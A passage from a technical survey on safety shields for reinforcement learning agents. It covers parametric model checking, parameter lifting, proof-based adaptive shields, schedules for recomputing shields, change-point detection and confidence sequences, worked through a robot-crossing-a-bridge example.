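The solution is x = p/(p + q). At p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, the risk is 4.8%, so a shield with a 5% limit permits the bridge. If new data raise the estimate of p to 0.02, the risk becomes 9.1% and the shield blocks it. The program needs only one addition and one division to update the risk, with no new model checking. It can also simplify the test in advance to p ≤ q/19, which is equivalent to a risk of at most 5%.

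In larger models, the program removes the states one at a time, a method called state elimination. For every transition from a state u into the removed state s, and every transition from s to another state v, it increases the probability of moving directly from u to v by

T(u, s) · T(s, v) / (1 − T(s, s))

The division accounts for any steps the robot spends waiting in s. Suppose the bridge has two spans, each with the same p and q, where q is now the chance of moving to the next span or the far bank. Eliminating the second span and then the first gives a total risk of p(p + 2q)/(p + q)², or 9.3% at p = 0.01 and q = 0.2.

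The result is always a rational function, one polynomial divided by another. The *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) describes PARAM, a tool that writes these functions on the transitions as it eliminates states. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, get the formula by solving all the equations together with a version of Gaussian elimination that avoids fractions in its intermediate steps.

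One symbol can appear in many places. If all wet tiles are equally slippery, one symbol can cover them all, and the program can pool its data. With 40 observations on each of 100 tiles, it gets one estimate from 4,000 observations instead of 100 estimates from 40 each. But if the tiles are not equally slippery, the average can hide an unusually dangerous one.

### Evaluating the formula at run time

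*Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) proposed this approach for software that has to check its own reliability while it runs. *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time* (Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi) gives a fuller account. Before deployment, a program derives a formula for each requirement. During operation, a monitor measures the current probabilities and puts them into the formulas. The researchers named the method WM, for "working mom", by analogy with cooking a meal in advance and warming it up later.

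One of Filieri and colleagues' applications is a network of small wireless sensors, where a node may lack the memory or processing power to run a full model checker. At run time, WM outperformed PRISM and another model checker, provided developers had anticipated which probabilities might change and these were a small fraction of the total. Filieri and colleagues say that treating every transition as variable would make the method impractical.

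A formula also shows which unknown matters most. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, raising p by 0.001 adds about 0.45 percentage points to the risk of falling from the single-span bridge, while raising q by the same amount lowers the risk by only about 0.02 points. The robot should therefore focus on measuring p. Filieri and colleagues use this kind of sensitivity analysis to find the likely cause of a violated requirement.

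Some formulas work as easily with intervals as with single values. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) describes a trading system that gets exchange rates from one web service and tries a second if the first is busy. If the services respond with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the system succeeds with probability p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. If tests place each probability between 0.8 and 0.9 with 95% confidence, the system's success probability is between 0.96 and 0.99 with about 90% confidence.

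### Where the formulas become impractical

Formulas can grow very quickly with the number of symbols. Fang and colleagues also modelled a larger trading system with six operations and two alternative services for each. The model had just 29 states and 58 transitions, but the services alone accounted for 24 symbols. Neither PRISM nor Storm could compute the formula within an hour.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the model into fragments, each with a single entry state:

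1. Compute a formula for the probability of leaving the fragment by each of its exits.
2. Replace the whole fragment with a single state that has those exit probabilities.
3. Compute the formula for the smaller model that remains.
4. Keep the formulas from steps 1 and 3 as a set, and evaluate them together.

The formulas stay short because the program never multiplies them out into one expression. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) points out that fragments can also divide a strongly connected component, since the agent may leave a fragment and later return to its entry. However, the program cannot split a set in which every state has transitions to all the others. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) saves space differently, by storing formulas as graphs.

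The robot's choices are a more serious problem for shields. The bridge formula describes a robot with one fixed way of behaving. If the robot can walk or crawl on each of ten spans, it has 1,024 possible policies, each with its own formula, and the lowest achievable risk is the smallest of the 1,024 results. Twenty spans give more than a million policies.

A designer can avoid this by picking one cautious policy, such as always crawling, and deriving the formula for that policy alone. As with a policy reused from an earlier model, the resulting shield can err only by blocking too much.

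The formulas above give the risk of ever falling, but many shields compute the risk over a fixed number of steps. For the single-span bridge, the risk within h steps still has a simple formula: p/(p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)ʰ). Most larger models have no such formula, and the risk over 100 steps can be a polynomial of degree 100 in the unknown probabilities.

A change in the graph can invalidate the formula. Suppose the robot can also turn back to the near bank, with probability r. The correct formula is then p/(p + q + r), but the old one omits r. A designer who expected this could have included r from the start and set it to zero. Otherwise, the program has to derive a new formula, although *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* gives an algorithm that does this with much less computation than starting over.

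Removing transitions can also cause problems. If someone locks the gate on the far bank, q falls to zero and the risk is 100% for any p above zero. If the robot also cannot fall, it is safe on the bridge, but the formula gives 0/0.

### Checking a whole region at once

Intervals are harder to use when a formula rises and then falls as a parameter increases. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the probability of reaching the target state is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. With q = 0.7, a program that tried only the two ends of the range for p would get 14.7% and 16.8%, and would miss the highest probability, which is 17.5% at p = 0.5.

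Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, avoid formulas altogether. Their method, parameter lifting, takes a region of parameter values and tries to certify all of it at once:

1. Treat each parameter as if it could take a different value in every state.
2. In each state, let an adversary choose the lowest or the highest value of each parameter there.
3. Compute the highest and lowest risk that the adversary can cause.
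4. If the highest is within the limit, mark the region safe. If the lowest is above the limit, mark it unsafe. Otherwise, split the region and repeat.

The first step loses information. In Heck and colleagues' example, the adversary can use p = 0.6 for the first factor and p = 0.3 for the second, which gives a bound of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29.4%. The true maximum is only 17.5%, but with this bound the method cannot yet confirm that the region meets a 20% limit. The region is then split at p = 0.4. The lower part has a bound of 19.6% and passes, but the upper part has a bound of 25.2% and needs further splits. The program has to check at least six regions before it can certify the whole range.

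Quatmann and colleagues measured how long the method took to classify at least 95% of the parameter space. The table compares two models with different numbers of unknowns.

| Model | States | Two unknowns | Four unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transmission protocol | 20,744 | 8 s | more than 1 hour |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 379 | under 1 s | 917 s |

For the vehicle, the number of regions rose from 162 to 621,175. Halving the range of every parameter splits a region into 4 smaller ones if there are two parameters, 16 if there are four, and more than a million if there are 20. The number of states mattered less. The method handled a model with 45 million states and two parameters in about 49 minutes.

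Parameter lifting can also handle an agent's choices by treating the agent and the adversary as two players in a game where some moves have random outcomes. Quatmann and colleagues check whether every policy meets the limit throughout a region, whereas a shield needs only one policy that does. The same game can check whether such a policy exists if the agent tries to minimise the risk.

A shield could then store a map of certified regions and look up the current estimate in it after each update. A robust shield would permit an action only if certified regions cover the whole uncertainty set.

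Some of the preparation is useful even without such a map. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) explains that Storm builds a template of the model once and fills in the numbers for each new region. Storm also simplifies in advance the parts that contain no unknowns, which makes each check much faster. A learner that recomputes its shield could use the same technique as long as the graph and the set of unknowns don't change.

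### More unknowns, and graphs that change

For a model whose states share parameters, deciding exactly whether a whole region is safe is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has no real root. For interval models without choices, where each probability varies independently, the same question takes polynomial time. Heck and colleagues tighten the bound by rewriting the model before lifting it. In their example, the program can merge the first two steps into one with probability p(1 − p), which is never above 25%. The bound then falls from 29.4% to the true maximum of 17.5% without splitting the region.

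This rewriting helped greatly on some models. With it, the program needed a single region and less than two seconds for a model with 100 parameters, whereas without it the program timed out after an hour on a version with five parameters. On other models the gain was smaller, and in some cases the rewriting took longer than the time it saved.

Heck and colleagues also allow parameters that switch parts of the graph on or off. They tested a power-management system with 16 such switches and two unknown probabilities. Checking all 65,536 versions together took 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking them one at a time. For a shield, a switch could represent a transition that the designer suspects is possible but nobody has observed.

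These results are for models without choices, so a shield would first have to fix the agent's policy, as with the formulas. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) report automated analysis of models with thousands of parameters in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*. But according to Heck and colleagues, methods on this scale look for one set of values that meets a requirement, so a good guess is enough. A robust shield instead needs a guarantee for every value that is still possible.

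### Proving safety before the numbers are known

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* replaces automatic model checking with proofs that people write with the help of software. An expert writes equations for the system, using symbols for the unknown quantities. The expert also writes a rule that permits actions based on bounds on those quantities, and proves that the rule keeps the system safe whenever the bounds are correct. During operation, a program computes the bounds from measurements and inserts them into the rule.

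In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. A train moving at speed v with guaranteed braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s, that is 400 metres if b is 0.5 m/s², but 250 metres if measurements show that b is at least 0.8 m/s². The shield permits acceleration only if the train would still have room to stop afterwards. The proof covers every value of b, so a better bound only requires recalculating the stopping distance.

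The unknown can also be a whole function, such as the slope at each point of the track. The designer assumes a limit on how quickly the slope changes, so a measurement at one point also bounds the slope nearby. Averaging measurements reduces the effect of sensor noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and the allowed chance of a wrong bound is one in 100 million, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56 m/s². An average of 25 needs only 0.11 m/s², plus an allowance for how much the slope could change over the distance to each measurement.

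Every new bound has some chance of being wrong, and the program subtracts this chance from a fixed total, ε. Once it has used up the total, it stops improving the bounds but keeps the ones it has. The researchers prove that the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the real system matches the assumptions.

This guarantee holds only if the software that chooses which measurements to average has no access to their values, since it could otherwise select only the favourable ones. The program also cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

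The researchers tested the method on several tasks. In the table below, the fixed shield used only the bounds known at the start, while the adaptive shield improved them. Both shields prevented all crashes, so the last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
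| Train on a fixed hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular, unfamiliar tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward that the fixed shield lost. The robot, which carried a lamp, gained the most. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk along the river until it could see the bridge, but it did not learn the task under the fixed shield. Each setting had only three runs, but the differences between the two shields were large compared with the variation.

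The shield added 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step at run time and lengthened training by less than 15%. The main burden is expert work. The four tasks required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. The other five each took an experienced user of the proof software less than an hour. Someone also has to write the equations and the safety rule, and the proofs do not cover a system that behaves differently from the equations.

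### When the safety requirement changes

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the designer knows how a robot moves but not where the obstacles are, so the safety requirement changes as the robot's sensors find new obstacles. Even on the paper's coarsest grid, the area around the robot has 400 cells. Any combination of them might contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for each combination would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ safety games.

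Instead, they compute one shield for each cell in advance, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, the program takes the shields for those cells and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This may leave some states with no action, for example if one shield permits only turning left and another only turning right. The program therefore removes those states and works backwards from them, as in an ordinary safety game.

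Corsi and colleagues prove that this gives the most permissive safe shield for the combined requirement. They replace continuous motion with a grid, so the result is exact only for the grid model, and the shield may block some actions that are safe in reality. Like Bajcsy and colleagues, they treat everything the robot cannot see yet as unsafe.

Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. While the robot was moving, combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. But the simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so a computation lasting a few seconds would be too slow. The robot also sometimes got stuck, a known problem with shields.

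The method depends on ruling out violations altogether. Two probabilistic shields, each limiting the risk of hitting one obstacle to 5%, might both permit an action with a 4% risk for each obstacle, even though the combined risk could be 8%. Corsi and colleagues leave quantitative requirements to future work. If the robot learns that it moves differently from the model, all the stored shields are out of date and have to be computed again.

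### Deciding whether to prepare in advance

Preparing in advance saves time overall only if the shield needs enough updates. Suppose a fresh computation for the 379-state vehicle model takes 0.1 seconds. Preparation would then save time within about ten updates with two unknowns, but with four unknowns it takes 917 seconds and would save time only after more than 9,000 updates. Brorholt and colleagues update the shield every 1,000 episodes by default, so 9,000 updates would take 9 million episodes.

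A vehicle may need a new shield before its next decision, so the time each update takes matters as well as the total time. Evaluating a short formula takes far less than a millisecond, while recomputing the safe region for the drone in wind took two minutes even with the fastest method. If the wind is one of only a few unknowns, hours of preparation before the flight may be worthwhile. Computing the shield in advance also lets engineers inspect the formula or proof before deployment.

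Recomputation works better when there are many unknowns. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities separately for every state and action, so a model with 2,000 states can have thousands of unknowns. Splitting each unknown's range in half once would produce more regions than any computer could check. An ordinary robust computation avoids this by handling each state and action separately, so the work in each sweep grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions.

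The two approaches can be combined. In a warehouse, for example, the floor's slipperiness may change every hour with the weather, while the robot's other probabilities change slowly as data accumulate. A program could keep slipperiness as a symbol and treat the other probabilities as fixed numbers. It would then evaluate the formula whenever the floor changes and derive a new one only when the other estimates have changed enough to matter.

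## How often should the shield be recomputed?

Frequent recomputation takes computing time and keeps changing the conditions under which the agent learns. Infrequent recomputation leaves the agent under an outdated shield for longer. The agent then earns less reward if the shield blocks actions that the new data would allow, and is less safe if the shield permits actions that the new data would rule out.

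Computing time is a serious limit only for large models, such as the model of the drone in wind, where each update took at least two minutes.

Waiting to recompute the shield exposes the robot at the river to more falls. Suppose the risk of falling jumps from 2% to 10%. A program that gives old data the weight of 100 crossings needs about 60 more crossings before its estimate passes the 5% limit. But if the robot crosses once per episode and the program recomputes the shield only every 1,000 episodes, the robot will on average cross about 560 times, and fall about 56 times, before the shield blocks the bridge.

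### Fixed intervals

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, such as the 500 seconds in the traffic experiments or the 1,000 episodes that Tappler and colleagues used. Brorholt and colleagues also used 1,000 episodes by default but tried four other delays. The table shows the average reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes that were unsafe, averaged over 100 runs.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
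|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

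No single delay was best in every environment. In the aircraft environment, longer delays made the final policy safer and barely reduced the reward. In the gravity environment, they raised the reward but also raised the share of unsafe episodes from none to 8.2%. The delay made no difference in the crossroads environment. The antlion results are the clearest evidence that frequent updates can do harm, since agents with delays of 250 or 500 episodes ended with much lower rewards and more violations.

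Brorholt and colleagues do not explain the pattern. One likely cause is that the fallback rule may permit almost every action before the first update, so a longer delay gives the agent more time to explore with few restrictions. After 250 episodes, the data cover only a few routes well, and a robust shield may then confine the agent to those. Waiting until 2,000 episodes provides about eight times as much data for judging the alternatives.

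This would explain the aircraft results, where the shield tended to keep the agent on an imperfect early route. It could also explain why reward and violations rose together in the gravity environment. More data near the gravity well would narrow the intervals there, and the shield could then permit visits to the riskier checkpoints. The sinkhole results fit less well, because rewards there were highest with the short delays.

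Another possible cause is that the agent needs time to adapt after each switch. In a run of 10,000 episodes, a delay of 250 means 39 switches, and a delay of 2,000 means 4. With the shorter delay, the next switch may come before the agent has recovered from the last one.

The experiment cannot distinguish these two explanations, because the same setting determined both the time of the first update and the gap between later ones. A run that waited 2,000 episodes before its first update and then updated every 250 would help distinguish them. The table also covers only final policies. Waiting longer for the first useful shield may lead to more violations during training, which matters if the agent learns in the real world.

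### Detecting when an update is needed

Recomputing the shield on a fixed schedule wastes work when little has changed. Pranger and colleagues list the caps on queue length for three traffic runs. In two of them, the caps stopped rising after 4,500 seconds, but the program kept rebuilding the shield every 500 seconds. Pranger and colleagues suggest recomputing only when recent observations no longer fit the model, but they did not test this.

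Their most general suggestion is to test statistically, for each state and action, whether recent transitions match the model's probabilities. But most state-action pairs in a large model have little data, and running many tests produces many false alarms. With 2,000 states, 4 actions and a 1% false-alarm rate, each check would raise about 80 alarms even if nothing had changed. Stricter tests would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real changes.

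For traffic, Pranger and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the average queue in each lane with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting changes. After each observation x, a program updates a running total C:

C ← max(0, C + x − m − k)

Here m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The program raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. Suppose the normal queue is 4 cars, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 10. In normal traffic, C tends to fall back to zero. If the average queue grows to 7 cars, C rises by about 2 per observation, and the program raises the alarm after about six observations. It then measures a new normal average and starts again.

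Averages like these work for traffic flow, but they can miss a change that matters for safety. If a car's brakes begin to fail in one rare situation, the average over all situations hardly changes.

In *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020) use a sudden widening of an interval to trigger a fuller analysis. Their intervals follow the same updating rule as LUI, so an interval can suddenly widen when the observed frequency moves outside the starting interval. Checking the width takes the same short time however much data there is.

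The fuller analysis estimates when the change happened. It treats each past observation as a possible change point and calculates how well one probability before it and another after it fit the data. It then uses the data after the change to set a new starting interval and recalculates the estimates from that point on. This took less than a second in the tests.

The table shows some of the results for a starting interval of 0.2 to 0.4. The numbers in the last two columns count observations.

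| True probability | Alarm | Estimated change point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.7 from observation 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3, then 0.5 from 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3, then 0.4 from 500 | none | none |
| 0.3, then 0.7 from 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 from 500 to 900, then 0.3 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 from 500 to 600, then 0.3 | none | none |
| Gradual rise from 0.3 to 0.7 between 500 and 900 | 1,003 | 651 |

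The estimates of sudden changes were accurate, but the alarms came late because the observed frequency covers all the data so far. In the first row, the event has occurred about 150 times in 500 observations when the probability changes. The observed frequency then takes about 167 more observations at the new rate to rise above 0.4. After 5,000 stable observations, it would take about 1,670.

The robot would have the same problem if the risk on the bridge rose suddenly after 1,000 crossings. With a starting interval of 0 to 5%, the trigger would fire only when the overall frequency of falls passed 5%, so it would give no earlier warning than the ordinary estimate.

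Zhao and colleagues also tested more sensitive settings. When the program used only the latest 500 observations, it detected the small change from 0.3 to 0.4 at observation 924. With a narrower starting interval, it detected the brief rise to 0.7 but missed the return to 0.3. With both settings together, it raised four false alarms while the true probability stayed at 0.3. These did little harm to the estimates, but each would also trigger a needless recomputation of a shield.

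They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle whose sensor slowed from 6 measurements a second to 2. The alarm came 58 seconds after the change, and the estimate of when the change happened was one second off. The vehicle could then go back and survey the stretch where it had taken too few measurements. A robot that fell from a bridge before the alarm could not undo the fall, so detection delays matter more for a shield.

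These methods look for changes in the environment, but a shield can also go out of date in a fixed environment because the program has more data. Recomputing then helps only if the new data would change which actions the shield permits. With the robust LUI intervals in the earlier example, the robot needs about 320 crossings before the shield permits the bridge, so recomputing after 50 or 100 crossings would gain nothing.

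For a shield without a horizon, the program can first run the one-sweep test of the old risk values. This test takes little computation and shows whether the old shield is still safe under the new model, but not whether it has become stricter than necessary.

### Updates that cannot wait

The program should update the shield immediately after some observations, such as a transition that the model had treated as impossible. An unexpected slip on tile 2, for example, means that stepping right from tile 1 is also unsafe. If the program recomputes the shield only every 1,000 episodes and each episode has 100 steps, the robot could take up to 100,000 more steps under a shield already known to be wrong. In a safety game, an immediate update usually takes little computation because the program can start from the old safe region.

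Other updates can wait if the shield is robust. When an interval narrows or the program rules out a transition, the old shield may block too much, but it does not become less safe. The program can collect these changes and process them at the next scheduled update. An optimistic shield may need to be recomputed urgently when an interval narrows, because the change can raise the lowest possible risk of a permitted action above the limit.

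A rise in an estimated probability is harder to judge because it may only reflect a short run of bad luck, in which case an immediate update would block an acceptable action. How long the program can wait depends on how serious the violation would be, and a trigger for catastrophic events cannot require many of them to happen first. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues make a related distinction in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* between regular events and singular ones, such as a catastrophic failure, and they learn a range of likely rates for both.

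An immediate update can also replace the shield in the middle of an episode, when the agent may be in a state that the new shield classifies as unsafe.

### Doubling epochs

A program can also base its schedule on how much data it has collected. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, a learning algorithm designed to maximize reward. UCRL2 divides training into epochs and follows one policy throughout each. An epoch ends when the agent is about to take an action that it has already taken in that state as many times during the epoch as in all earlier epochs combined. If the agent had never taken that action there before, one use during the epoch is enough to meet this condition. UCRL2 then computes a new policy from all the data.

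The rule suits the way estimates improve, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Going from 1,000 observations to 1,100 narrows the margin by only about 5%, while going to 2,000 narrows it by 29%.

The number of updates grows slowly because each doubling needs more data than the one before. A state-action pair whose count has doubled K times must have at least 2ᴷ observations. For a given total number of steps, the number of doublings is highest when the agent uses all pairs equally often. With S states, A actions and T steps, each pair then has T/(SA) observations. Jaksch and colleagues add the epochs that end with the first use of a pair, and prove that for T of at least SA the number of epochs is at most

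SA · log₂(8T/(SA))

With 400 states, 4 actions and a million steps, the bound is about 19,700 updates, about 50 times fewer than updating after every step. Updating every 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each would take only 10 updates, and this fixed schedule would stay below the bound until training reached about 4 billion steps.

The bound assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair equally often. If the agent visited only 50 of the 1,600 pairs, the bound would be about 860 updates. A simpler schedule could apply the same idea to training as a whole and update the shield after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 episodes. This schedule would fit Brorholt and colleagues' finding that the first update changes the shield most, but it ignores how the new data are distributed among the actions.

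Jaksch and colleagues also consider environments that change a limited number of times. The program deletes all its data and restarts UCRL2 at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where ℓ is the number of periods between changes. With 10 periods and a million steps, it restarts 464 times, and the gaps between restarts grow from a few steps to about 6,500. Each restart would return a robust shield to the early phase in which every uncertain action looks dangerous.

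### How few updates can a learner manage?

Later research looked for learning algorithms that change their policy as rarely as possible, because deploying a new policy can take a lot of resources. In these results, K is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps per episode, and O(…) leaves out constant factors.

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) gives an algorithm that needs O(H³SA log K) switches. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to O(HSA log log T), where T is the total number of steps. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20 and log₂ log₂ T is about 4.3.

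When an environment has too many states to count separately, researchers describe each state and action by d features. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) gives an algorithm that needs O(dH log K) policy switches over K episodes of H steps each. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023) extends the doubling rule to a broader class of environments. Its algorithm keeps a matrix summarizing the data for each step of an episode, and updates the policy when the determinant of one of these matrices has doubled. With 10 features, 20 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, this allows at most about 2,700 updates, however many states there are.

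The number of switches also has a lower limit. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* proves that an algorithm with at most HSA/2 switches can lose at least a quarter of the maximum possible reward in some environments, however long it trains. A learner needs enough policy changes to try every action in every state.

These limits apply to the agent's policy, which can change while the shield stays the same. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, Q-learning could revise the policy after every step, while the shield was fixed for 1,000 episodes. So the results do not show that a shield needs thousands of updates.

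### Safety between updates

The guarantees for UCRL2 and the low-switching algorithms bound regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. They don't bound how often the agent violates a safety requirement. A fall counts only as lost reward. UCRL2 is also optimistic, so it tries any action that might turn out well.

Jaksch and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. This assumption fails if a robot can fall into the river and not get out. A shield may also break it by putting parts of the environment out of reach. UCRL2 cannot handle unreachable states because its calculations continue to allow for the possibility that they could be reachable and offer high rewards.

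Even for reward, the guarantee becomes useful only after very long training. The proven limit on regret is 34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability of error. With 400 states, 4 actions, a million steps and δ = 5%, this limit exceeds 100 million even if D is 1, while an agent that can earn at most 1 unit of reward per step cannot lose more than a million.

Some learning algorithms include a safety requirement, usually a budget for the expected cost of an episode. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes several ways to count violations of such a budget. Suppose a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05. If the count adds up the differences from the budget, an episode with a 1% risk of a fall cancels out one with a 9% risk. A stricter count adds only the amounts above the budget. The strictest requirement is that every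 episode stays within the budget. OptPess-LP, the first algorithm to meet this requirement while steadily reducing its average regret, has to know a safe policy in advance, such as always taking the road.

A robust shield can protect the agent between updates in a similar way. If the environment does not change and the true probabilities lie within the intervals, each limit that the old shield guarantees still holds however long the next update is delayed, although a longer delay reduces the agent's reward.

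More frequent updates can make such a guarantee harder to keep, because each new set of intervals is another chance to miss the true probabilities. To keep the total chance of error for one transition at 5% over 40 updates, a program could allow each update a 0.125% chance of error. The Hoeffding margin would then be 41% wider than for a single update, and the program would need twice as much data to bring it back to the same width. With 4 updates, the margin would be 17% wider. UCRL2 doesn't need the number of updates in advance, because it allows a smaller chance of error at each later step so that the total stays below δ.

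If the environment changes, the doubling rule can leave an outdated shield in place for a long time. Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge 1,000 times when the risk of falling jumps to 10%. Unless the count for some other action doubles first, the next update comes after another 1,000 crossings and about 100 falls. A program that uses doubling to schedule routine updates also needs a separate trigger for new dangers.

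## Can learning be arranged so that no action is ever withdrawn?

Yes, if the environment does not change, the shield uses an absolute limit, and the program never readmits a probability that it has already ruled out. Ordinary confidence intervals do not meet the last condition.

Suppose the robot at the river has fallen 42 times in 2,100 crossings. The estimated risk is 2% and the 95% Hoeffding interval has an upper bound of 4.96%, so a robust shield with a 5% limit permits the bridge. In the next 100 crossings, the robot falls five times. The extra data narrows the margin by 0.07 percentage points but raises the estimate by 0.14, so the upper bound rises to 5.03% and the shield withdraws the bridge. This is not unusual, since a robot with a true risk of 2% would fall five or more times in about one in 20 batches of 100 crossings.

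To fix this, the program intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, keeping the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound computed so far for each probability. The uncertainty sets are then nested, so the upper bound for the bridge stays at 4.96% and the bridge stays open.

Never withdrawing an action also removes an obstacle to convergence. With 400 states and 4 actions, a shield that only adds actions can change at most 1,600 times. After the last change, the agent learns under a fixed shield, which is the condition Koenighofer and colleagues give for the usual convergence guarantees.

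### Bounds that hold at every update

The intersection misses the true probability if any of the intervals does. The program therefore needs intervals that are all correct at once.

One way to get them is to divide the permitted error among the updates. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the difference lies in where "for all t" stands:

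- **Ordinary intervals:** for all t, P(p lies in Cₜ) ≥ 95%
- **Confidence sequence:** P(for all t, p lies in Cₜ) ≥ 95%

One construction comes from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. They divide time into epochs, each ending at, for example, twice the sample size of the one before, and give each epoch a share of the permitted error α. The shares shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay within α. Scaled to yes-or-no outcomes such as falls, their simplest formula gives this margin after t trials:

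0.85 · √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / t)

After 2,100 crossings, the margin is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a single Hoeffding interval. If the robot falls on 2% of its crossings, the shield permits the bridge after about 4,900 crossings instead of 2,050. Howard and colleagues also give tighter bounds that must be computed numerically. One of these stays within twice the width of a standard fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

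Confidence sequences also suit a learning loop because they remain valid whatever rule decides when to stop collecting data, as Howard and colleagues prove. Dividing the error among updates works if the sample size at each update is fixed in advance, but the robot's number of crossings depends on what happened in earlier ones. For example, a run of falls can lead the shield to block the bridge, and data collection then stops just after that unlucky run. A program that divides the error instead can recompute the interval only at preset counts, such as 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 102,400 crossings. Each of those 11 intervals has a margin 28% wider than a single interval would have.

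The type of bound can matter more than the nesting. Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes as variable as the toss of a fair coin, and a rare event varies much less. In simulations by Howard and colleagues with an event of probability 1%, the Hoeffding bounds were far too wide, while bounds that took account of the low frequency were much narrower. (Simply plugging in the estimated variance made the intervals too narrow, and they missed the true value too often.)

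Clopper–Pearson intervals also adapt to rare events, because they come directly from the binomial distribution. The upper bound is the highest fall risk that would still give a 2.5% chance of seeing no more falls than the robot had. The table shows how many times a robot that falls on 2% of crossings must cross the bridge before a shield with a 5% risk limit permits it.

| Interval | Valid at one update | Valid at 40 preset updates |
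|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 2,050 | about 4,100 |
| Clopper–Pearson | about 200 | about 480 |

With Clopper–Pearson intervals, nesting over 40 updates takes less than a quarter of the data that a single Hoeffding interval needs.

Brorholt and colleagues divide the permitted error of their PAC intervals among the transitions but not among the updates, and they don't intersect the intervals. Their guarantee therefore applies to each update separately, and the shield can withdraw actions by chance. Nesting the intervals would make them only slightly wider. In a model with 4,000 uncertain transitions, the program already divides its 10% chance of error by 4,000, and dividing it again among nine updates widens the margin by 9%.

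### From safe experiments to safe movement

Statisticians Darling and Robbins (1967) pointed out that the running intersection of a confidence sequence is also a valid confidence sequence. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) made early use of this in safe learning with SafeOpt, an algorithm they presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt looks for the best of many options, such as settings for electrodes that stimulate an injured spinal cord, without trying any whose result falls below a safety threshold. It predicts the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for each option.

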